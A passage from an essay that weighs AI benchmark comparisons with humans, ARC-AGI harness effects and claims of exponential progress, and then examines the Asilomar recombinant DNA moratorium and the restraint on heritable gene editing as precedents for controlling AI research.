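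The researchers had only 6 percent of the scores they would have had if every model and every group of people had taken every test. On average, each model or group had about six scores. Repeated runs of the computer search found different answers that fitted the scores about equally well. The researchers therefore added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at everything, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. The runs then agreed on what the four abilities were, but four of the ten runs still placed the groups of people differently. In those four runs, the best models were worse than average people at abstract puzzles.

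The assumption about experts also affects the result. Experts mostly took difficult tests in their own fields, while other people took the puzzles. The researchers therefore partly assumed the experts' lead on puzzles, though a chemist with a doctorate may be no better than other people at puzzles with coloured grids.

The models' lead in science is based on more direct comparisons, but it probably means less than it seems to. Every model since 2023 in the analysis scored above every group of people, but hardly anyone thinks a chatbot from 2023 was a better scientist than a committee of experts. The tests reward knowing a little about every part of a subject, which is easier for a model trained on much of the internet than for a person who has studied one part of chemistry for ten years. Even experts in the relevant field scored only 43.3 percent on the chemistry test.

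Haznitrama and colleagues found that models and people can also fail at different parts of the same task. In one of their games, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people averaged 90 percent when they had to remember their own moves and 98 percent when they could see a record of them, so memory was the hard part for people. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on a harder version that used pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 63 to 99 percent when it also received the same information in words. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with the same versions of the tasks as people did.

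The ranking between people and models is therefore much less consistent than the ranking among models. It depends on the subject and even on whether the question contains a picture. This is what Kelly predicted, and it means that "AI has reached human level" is a poor description of any present model. But it doesn't make "smarter than humans" meaningless. The researchers could say whether people or models were ahead on each of the four abilities, and a future model far ahead on all of them would be smarter than people under any reasonable weighting.

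### Puzzles and the software around a model

By December 2026 the results on abstract puzzles were already out of date. ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, was one of the tests that had defined this ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the winner of the year's public competition scored 91.25 percent, up from the previous winner's 24.03 percent, and that three other teams passed 85 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The September researchers had expected models to reach expert level on puzzles in spring 2027, which now looks too late.

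The newer ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best models scored under 1 percent. Scores then rose quickly, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two settings used with GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed the game's history when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

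The next model's score also depended on the harness. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the higher score to the software. That goes too far, because a harness cannot play a game without a model. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

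People keep their memories while they play, so it seems fair to let a model keep its reasoning too. But the more a company adapts the harness, the software around the model, to one test, the less we can learn from the score about other tasks. Having two scores for one model on the same test also makes it harder to rank minds. For someone worried about what AI can do, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because people who use a model can choose its harness.

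High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so none is superintelligent.

### Has AI been growing exponentially?

Kelly argued in 2017 that only the inputs to AI, such as computing power and money, were growing exponentially. He found "zero evidence" that intelligence was growing exponentially by any measure, and wrote that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years or even every ten. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for forecasting exponential progress, partly agreed. He told Kelly that AI rises one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computation than the last.

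Chess ratings support their view. In another post for Princeton CITP, Felten showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computers and algorithms improved exponentially. The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player 100 points ahead should score 64 percent against the weaker player.

Whether chess programs improved exponentially depends on the unit. In the Elo system, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a program 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, and one 800 points ahead has odds of 100 to 1. A straight line on a graph of ratings is therefore an exponential curve on a graph of odds. Both graphs would be correct, and nothing about chess makes either one the true measure of skill.

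Other measures of AI have the same ambiguity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has grown exponentially since 2019. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Kelly's claim that no measure shows exponential growth is therefore no longer true.

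This does not show that Opus 4.6 was more than twice as smart as Opus 4.5. If minutes were the natural unit of intelligence, the step between these two models would be larger than all the progress in AI before them. Epoch's index has risen in closer to a straight line over the same years, but it has no natural unit either. Epoch set the scale by giving one older model a score of 130 and another a score of 150, and it could have chosen 13 and 15. The sizes of the gaps between models also depend on the shape of the S-curve in the formula. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but stretch some gaps more than others.

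Kelly is right that nobody has a scale on which "twice as smart" has a definite meaning. But this weakens his claim that AIs are not getting twice as smart every ten years, since nobody could check it. The lack of such a scale doesn't rule out calling one system smarter than another, which requires only an order, just as people could tell that summer was warmer than winter before they had thermometers.

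### Are humans at the limit?

Kelly also doubts that intelligence can grow without end. He writes that temperature, space and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason is probably finite too. He asks why humans can't already be "at the maximum".

Kelly is probably right that intelligence has a limit, since any brain or computer has a finite amount of matter and energy to work with. But people could still be far from that limit, just as sprinters are far from the speed of light. Chess was already a clear counterexample in 2017, because programs had been beating the best human players for years. Kelly could have answered that chess is a narrow skill, the kind at which he had always expected machines to win.

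Mathematics is a better test, because it has occupied some of the cleverest people for centuries and there will always be more problems to solve. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI systems have recently resolved several open problems.

Counts of solved problems can be misleading. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of these changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. A problem can also stay open for decades because few people have tried it, though this is less likely for a well-known problem such as the cycle double cover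 conjecture.

AI also still fails at most of the hard problems that remain. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. A system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. But Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, and the easier ones had already been solved, so solving two on that budget would be a very good result for a human mathematician.

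These results show that people had not reached the limit of what can be done in mathematics, because machines have found proofs that mathematicians had missed. They don't show that the machines think more deeply than the best mathematicians, since a system of ordinary ability might get the same results by trying thousands of approaches without getting tired. Kelly could call this speed rather than intelligence, but people competing with such a system would still lose.

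Kelly may still be right about some abilities. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. People may also be close to the best possible at more useful skills, such as recognising a friend's face. But his suggestion is reassuring only if people are near the limit in the skills that decide conflicts, such as planning, persuasion and inventing new technology, and he offers no evidence that they are.

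## Recombinant DNA research and the Asilomar guidelines

Russell gives a two-part reply in *Human Compatible* to the claim that AI research cannot be controlled. He first complains that researchers who hear about a risk from advanced AI reply that banning AI research is impossible, although nobody has proposed a ban. He then cites work on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms, as a precedent for halting research. Alexander's summary in his *Book Review* leaves out the complaint, and for the precedent it mentions only the ethical agreements on gene editing.

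### Raising a risk without proposing a ban

Russell admits that talk of a ban makes sense as a response to one worry, which he calls the gorilla problem. The problem is whether humans can keep control of a world that contains machines smarter than themselves, given how gorillas have fared alongside humans. Solving it by never building such machines does require restricting research.

But Russell thinks recent warnings are mostly about what he calls the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got what he asked for. A machine could likewise pursue exactly the objective its designers gave it, with results they never wanted. The remedy is better design, and Russell argues that a machine that is never in conflict with people would also solve the gorilla problem. People who give these warnings are asking for safety research rather than a ban.

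The distinction is sound, but it applies to less of the debate now than it did in 2019, when Russell could write that discussions of the King Midas problem generally avoided proposing limits on research. Some prominent critics of AI have since asked for a ban or a pause, so they need an answer to the claim that nobody can control research. The biological precedent therefore matters more to them than it did to Russell.

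### How the halt began

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join genes from a monkey virus, SV40, to other DNA. According to Yi (2025), the most contentious part, putting the combined DNA into bacteria, originated with Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and the bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut.

Mertz described the plan at a workshop that June, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy that followed. Pollack feared that a virus used in research might turn out to cause cancer in people. SV40 had already contaminated some polio vaccine, though the millions who received it showed no sign of extra cancers. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed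 that part of the experiment.

Russell writes that two meetings at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, led first to a moratorium and then to safety guidelines, but the order of events was different. At the first meeting, in January 1973, about 100 scientists discussed tumour viruses, and the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA. The second meeting, in February 1975, ended the moratorium.

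The moratorium grew out of a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut the same way. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to combine two plasmids (small rings of DNA found in bacteria) that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." On the last morning, the remaining scientists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

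The Academy put Berg in charge. He and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974, and on 18 July they published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. Berg's group also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The halt therefore covered only part of the field, and scientists knew roughly when they would reconsider it.

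The halt lasted just over seven months. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that scientists everywhere observed it, even though some thought it unnecessary. Nobody inspected laboratories, so someone could have broken the halt in secret. But biologists earn credit by publishing first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the breach.

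There is also direct evidence that the moratorium restrained scientists from work they wanted and were able to do. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent Berg's group a 16-page memorandum promising to give up experiments of the first kind that he had already begun.

### Four days in February 1975

The second Asilomar meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press.

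The participants argued a great deal. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had helped call for the moratorium but now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a more constructive idea, biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how the courts might treat a scientist whose experiment hurt someone. By Fredrickson's account, the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

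The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and the participants voted on it shortly before lunch on the last day. Only four or five opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

The agreement called for stricter precautions in experiments with a higher estimated risk. The organisers' final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of precaution.

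| Level of risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be much more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
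| Moderate | The new organism could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria and viruses that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorous tests of the weakened organisms |

Researchers could use these levels to decide how much containment an experiment needed. Cloning random pieces of mammal DNA required moderate containment, because the DNA might carry hidden viruses able to infect people. The same work with frog DNA usually required only low containment.

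The organisers also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, whatever the precautions. These involved DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or more than 10 litres of a culture able to make harmful products. The organisers expected to revise all these rules as evidence came in, and thought it wise to start with the strictest ones.

### From advice to rules

The day after the meeting, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the draft as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them.

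Accounts differ on why companies complied. Grace writes that nobody required companies to follow the guidelines, yet they followed them more rigorously than most universities, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. The National Library of Medicine writes that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to compel the few private laboratories in the field to comply. In both accounts the companies were under control, but if the agencies compelled them, their good record is little evidence of voluntary restraint.

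University scientists did not always follow the guidelines. In 1977 a San Francisco team that had cloned a mammalian gene did not tell reporters that it had, apparently by accident, breached them.

Many people outside science wanted stricter control. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated banning the research entirely, including at Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, 2015). The city later set up a committee to review experiments and visit laboratories. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Fredrickson estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working hours in those years. He preferred guidelines to laws because the NIH could revise them more easily.

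The NIH's revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and eased the requirements for work with *E. coli*, which had caused no harm. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research, though since 2000 they have barred funding for heritable changes to human genes.

### Why the scientists went along

The field was small enough for Berg to invite many of its leading figures to a single conference centre. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that this made a voluntary agreement easier. The NIH paid for most of the research in the United States, so scientists who ignored its guidelines risked losing their grants. That helps explain why they obeyed the guidelines, but not why they had kept to the earlier moratorium, which no funder enforced.

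During the moratorium, who was asking and how little they asked for probably mattered more. Berg and his colleagues were among the most respected molecular biologists in the world, and Berg had already put off one of his own experiments. They kept the list of forbidden experiments short partly so that others would accept it. A biologist who had to wait seven months, while competitors waited too, lost much less than one told to abandon the work.

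Scientists also feared that politicians would restrict them, perhaps badly, if they did not restrict themselves, and few of them yet stood to make much money from the work. Berg later said that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban. Rees thinks commercial pressure and stronger competition would make such an agreement harder to reach today.

### Were the rules needed, and who wrote them?

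The dangers that worried Berg's group never appeared. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research had not accidentally produced any new epidemic pathogen. Some biologists had wanted to go much further than the moratorium. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) reports that the biochemist Liebe Cavalieri suggested the Nobel committee announce that it would never give a prize in the field, but Berg won one in 1980.

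Nautilus credits biologists' extreme care with preventing the disasters that Cavalieri and others had predicted. Care may have helped, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. The disasters did not happen even after the NIH relaxed most of the rules, and Grace found that the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its designers believed, so the danger was probably small from the start.

That does not make the moratorium a mistake. As Grace points out, people can reasonably guard against a disaster that they think unlikely, and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice. Berg was less sure. A February 2025 essay in the magazine Distillations recalls that a television interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. He said it had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

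Scientists held back when they thought the research might be dangerous, so the case is evidence against the claim that nobody can control research, even if the danger was not real. But because the research did not prove deadly, the case does not show whether biologists would have given it up for good if it had. Grace doubts that they would have found this easy, because many badly wanted to continue their experiments and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

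The organisers also kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda, though one working group warned about military uses and recommended a treaty against them. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, defended the narrow agenda, saying the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. They are probably right, but the narrow agenda means Asilomar offers little evidence about what happens when a government wants a weapon, or when people disagree about values rather than hazards.

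Other critics objected to scientists writing their own rules. Berg chose the final guest list, and most of the guests would benefit if the research went ahead. An activist group, Science for the People, sent the meeting an open letter demanding public participation, but the attendees never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH had a conflict of interest because it funded the research it regulated. The government added members of the public to the NIH's committee in 1978, and Fredrickson, who had been reluctant, came to think they had calmed the dispute.

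Self-interest probably did bias the scientists. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the affair, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had concerned his own work. But the scientists were also more willing to obey the rules because they had influenced them. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. This fairly describes the moratorium, but it fits the later guidelines less well because the NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding.

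### Borrowing the model for AI

Scientists, lawyers, historians and ethicists returned to Asilomar in 2000 to discuss whether the approach could work again. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that the participants concluded the original model was no longer appropriate. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, assurances about containment did not settle the public's ethical and commercial concerns, and scientists now had financial interests in the outcome. In an essay for the Nobel Prize website marking the thirtieth anniversary, Berg also doubted that the model could settle current conflicts.

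AI researchers have tried to follow the example of the recombinant DNA guidelines. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. They covered research, ethics and long-term issues, and thousands of people and organisations have since signed them.

Blue and Hogan object that this repeated the undemocratic side of the original, since the people who build a technology again set the terms for regulating it. They also complain that the principles are vague, which is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to control research. A biologist in 1975 could check whether an experiment needed an airlock, or whether 12 litres of culture was too much. It is hard to see how a laboratory could break the AI principle that calls for a "constructive and healthy"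 exchange between researchers and policy-makers.

Another difference is that the biologists wrote their rules during a pause in research, while the AI researchers wrote their 2017 principles as work continued. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause only in March 2023. The principles were voluntary, and no body like the NIH was prepared to make them a condition of funding. They show that AI researchers could agree on general aims, which is much less than the biologists achieved.

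### How much the case refutes

The guidelines are a counterexample to the claim that nobody can steer research. For several years, the guidelines determined which organisms biologists in several countries used, what precautions they took and which experiments they avoided, while the field kept advancing.

The moratorium also refutes the claim that slowing research is impossible, because Curtiss and others stopped work that they could have continued. It is a modest example, since it lasted only seven months and most of biology carried on as usual.

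Asilomar does not show that anyone can stop a line of research permanently, because Berg's group never tried to. They wanted time to make the work safe, and most of them expected to resume it. The case is also weak evidence about research with large profits and many competitors, since the biologists reached their agreement before their field had either. Russell drew a mixed lesson for AI from the history of genetic research, and he put more weight on the much longer restraint on editing inherited human genes.

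## The restraint on editing inherited human genes

Russell's best precedent for controlling research is the restraint on germline editing. Germline editing means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. Scientists have had a practical tool for this for more than a decade, and some people are eager to use it, but as far as anyone knows, only one scientist has made gene-edited babies.

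### A cheap tool with few patients

Biologists adapted CRISPR for gene editing in 2012. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, where the enzyme cuts both strands. As the cell repairs the break, it may copy in a corrected sequence if scientists have supplied a short piece of DNA containing one. To edit an embryo, scientists inject these ingredients into the egg at about the time of fertilisation. In theory, every cell that develops from it will carry the change, including those that later make eggs or sperm.

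According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), the scientist Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024 that embryo editing could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. He later co-founded an embryo-editing company. Gene therapies given after birth routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, partly because doctors must get the editing molecules into the right organ.

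Embryo editing is still unsafe. The editing enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and a faulty repair can delete DNA. Newer versions, called base editing and prime editing, rewrite DNA without cutting through both strands, which makes these errors less likely. But an embryo can end up as a mosaic, with different edits in different cells, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful error and the clinic tests five cells at random, the chance that all five look healthy is 0.9^5, or 59 percent.

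Russell writes that germline editing has "huge potential", but few patients need it. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can use IVF to produce several embryos, test them and implant a healthy one. Couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease can have a healthy child of their own only through editing. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Numbers are higher elsewhere. Sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of such couples because of sickle cell disease.

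The larger market would be parents who want taller or cleverer children. Experts doubt that editing would work well for a trait such as intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing. So patients in rich countries have lost very little from the restraint so far, which must have made it easier to keep.

### Laws, pledges and licences

The NIH's refusal to approve funding, which Russell dates to 2000, could stop only scientists who wanted NIH money. National rules apply more widely, and Russell wrote that over fifty countries had legal prohibitions. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), a survey of 106 countries, found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Dalhousie University (2020) reported that five of the 75 allowed possible exceptions and that no country explicitly permitted the practice. The survey counted guidelines and codes as well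 as laws, so a violation would not necessarily lead to prison in all 75.

Rules on laboratory research are looser. Only 23 countries prohibited scientists from editing embryos that nobody would implant, and 11 explicitly allowed it.

In the United States, the prohibition is a provision of roughly 100 words that Congress has added to its spending bills every year for about a decade. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any clinical trial that involves edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Congress could lift the prohibition by leaving the provision out of the next bill.

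These rules have only really been tested since around 2012. Before CRISPR, hardly anyone could have edited a chosen gene in a human embryo, so the early prohibitions prevented very little, and those decades shouldn't be counted as a success for the rules.

Scientists responded quickly. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington, and its organisers declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The second condition was vague, since nobody had a way to tell when society had reached a consensus.

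The companies Intellia Therapeutics and CRISPR Therapeutics also pledged in late 2015 not to modify eggs, sperm or embryos, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, which licenses base and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit germline use.

The companies gave up little by doing this. They wanted to treat patients by editing body cells, and children do not inherit those edits. A scandal over gene-edited babies could have damaged that business. In 2023 the FDA approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease.

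### He Jiankui's experiment

The one known violation took place in China, where He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. In 2018 one woman gave birth to twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana. Another couple had a child from an edited embryo the following year.

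The experiment had almost no medical purpose. Clinics can already keep a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. According to the team's own data, one of the twins kept a normal copy of the gene, so she could still catch the virus.

On 25 November 2018, just before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, MIT Technology Review reported on the trial after finding documents in a Chinese registry. He Jiankui then announced the births in online videos and defended his work at the summit. Several American scientists already knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, but none had made what they knew public.

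His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for illegal medical practice. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The court also found that the team had forged ethics documents.

Prosecutors had to use a general law on practising medicine because no Chinese law made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Guidelines from 2003 forbade it but set no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, an amendment to China's criminal law has made implanting an edited human embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison.

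The scandal also led scientists to ask for firmer international rules, though no treaty followed. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called for a moratorium on making gene-edited children, exempting laboratory research and the treatment of body cells. The next month 62 scientists, bioethicists and biotechnology executives asked the US health secretary to work towards a binding global moratorium, according to ASGCT's *Scientific Leaders Call For Global Moratorium on Germline Gene Editing* (2019).

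### Did the restraint fail?

A sceptic can say that the restraint failed the first time a determined scientist tested it. The 2015 statement and the Chinese guidelines did not deter He Jiankui, and people who knew about the experiment kept quiet. By the time the court punished him, three children had altered genes that they may pass on.

But he is still the only person known to have done it. Many people have the skills to inject an embryo, and IVF led to about 96,000 births in 2023 in the United States alone. Others have wanted to go ahead but held back. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he hoped to implant edited embryos but would seek approval first, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. China could have celebrated He Jiankui's work as a scientific first, but it jailed him and toughened its law. In *Human Compatible*, Russell judged the consensus "almost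 completely successful" so far, and noted that the work had not moved underground or to countries without rules.

The evidence fits Russell's reading better. One violation doesn't prove that a rule has failed, any more than one murder proves that laws against murder have failed. But "almost completely successful" can only describe the cases that people know about. He Jiankui wanted recognition, so he was always going to announce the births, but a private clinic with rich clients would have good reasons to keep an edited baby secret.

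Whether one violation in all those years is an acceptable record also depends on how much harm one violation can do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk. If a single developer could build a superintelligence that nobody could control, a rule that everyone else obeyed would only delay the disaster.

### Companies and a ten-year moratorium

The restraint faced little commercial pressure until 2025, when several companies appeared at once. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had studied embryo editing in Oregon, told Undark that before that, he had seen no sign in six years of anyone wanting to take it to clinics.

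In May 2025 three organisations in the field called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing inherited human genes (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The statement from the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few uses that other therapies could not serve, and no global agreement on the ethics. The call had no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). But the Alliance represents biotechnology companies, so its support means that much of the industry wants the restraint to continue.

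The new companies do not. Preventive, which Harrington co-founded, has money from Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and from OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley’s race to produce genetically engineered humans*. Two others, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, had closed by April 2026, citing money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics.

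Kleeman's (2026) interview with Tie is headlined *‘There is no way to stop this’*, which is the uncontrollability argument. Tie, who was once married to He Jiankui, has a company, Origin Genomics, to promote. Her plans suggest that the law does constrain her, since they include a legal strategy she would not need if nobody could stop her. Origin Genomics announced that it would operate only in the United States, with independent ethics oversight. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, she has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way round the federal prohibition.

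Other founders have considered going abroad. Undark reports that Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates, and that a founder of Bootstrap Bio talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Russell wrote in 2019 that work had not moved to such places. There is still no public evidence of an edited pregnancy in either place, but his point is now weaker.

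The technical obstacles are also shrinking. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University had used base editing on single-cell human embryos. The embryo-screening company Nucleus Genomics supported the research. The geneticist Alexis Komor said that the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement". The essay *Human Possibilities* argued that the episode showed the moratorium could not be enforced, since the head of one of the societies behind it could only complain.

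The essay is right that the societies could not punish anyone. But Egli's team did not start a pregnancy, and scientists had already been editing embryos in laboratories for years. The prohibition that Russell cited concerns gene-edited babies, and many countries enforce it with legal penalties. The experiment matters more as a sign that the restraint may not last. Many scientists have refrained because the technique was too dangerous, and that reason will weaken as the technique improves.

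Governments have not yet lifted their restrictions on heritable editing. South Africa came close in 2024, when its national research ethics guidelines set conditions for the practice, although an existing law appears to forbid it. In the United States, some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration might relax the rules because it supports IVF and deregulation. The prohibition was still in force in September 2026, when *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) described Origin Genomics' attempt to show that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks.

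### Russell's mixed verdict

Alexander's *Book Review* treats the agreements on gene editing as an obvious example of people controlling research. Russell was more careful and called the lesson for AI "mixed". He thought the case showed that people can hold back from a promising line of research, but that germline editing is easier to control because it is easy to identify, is one specific use of wider knowledge, requires special equipment and human subjects, and belongs to a field that governments already regulate closely. General-purpose AI, he wrote, has none of these features. That was a fair description in 2019, but it is only partly true of the most capable AI models of 2026.

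Germline editing is still much easier to identify than the creation of a dangerous AI. A court can decide whether a doctor implanted an edited embryo, and the evidence stays in the child's DNA for life. Creating a dangerous AI involves no comparable act, because developers often have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. Russell added that nobody had yet found a plausible form for regulation that would curtail AI research. The main candidate since then has been a limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Regulators could measure compute, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

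The second feature, that germline editing is one specific use of wider knowledge, may be the hardest to reproduce in AI. Biologists could give up edited babies and go on using CRISPR in crops, laboratory animals and sick adults. AI developers could likewise give up superintelligence and keep narrow tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. But much of a frontier model's commercial value comes from its ability to plan and carry out long tasks. The same ability would make a more capable model dangerous, so a rule against the danger would also remove some of what customers pay for.

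Russell's point about equipment is now the most outdated. He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic and materials that an ordinary molecular biology lab can buy. Training a frontier model takes a huge data center with specialised chips and a large supply of electricity. Few organisations can afford one, and it would be hard to hide. In this respect, frontier AI should be easier to control than embryo editing. This advantage shrinks once training ends, because anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it and run it on far less hardware. Better algorithms could also let developers train equally capable models in smaller data centers.

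Embryo editors need human subjects in a way that AI developers do not. An edited embryo becomes a child only if a woman agrees to carry it for nine months, and her doctors have a duty to protect her. This gives several people a chance to refuse and limits how fast anyone can proceed. AI companies depend on their employees, who can also refuse or warn the public, but training a model does not require a patient's consent.

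The American prohibition on edited babies could be so short because the FDA already controlled clinical trials. Doctors could also lose their licences, and hospitals had ethics committees. AI had no such system in 2019, and some governments have only recently adopted rules for frontier developers. Governments can reduce this difference by building the institutions that AI lacks.

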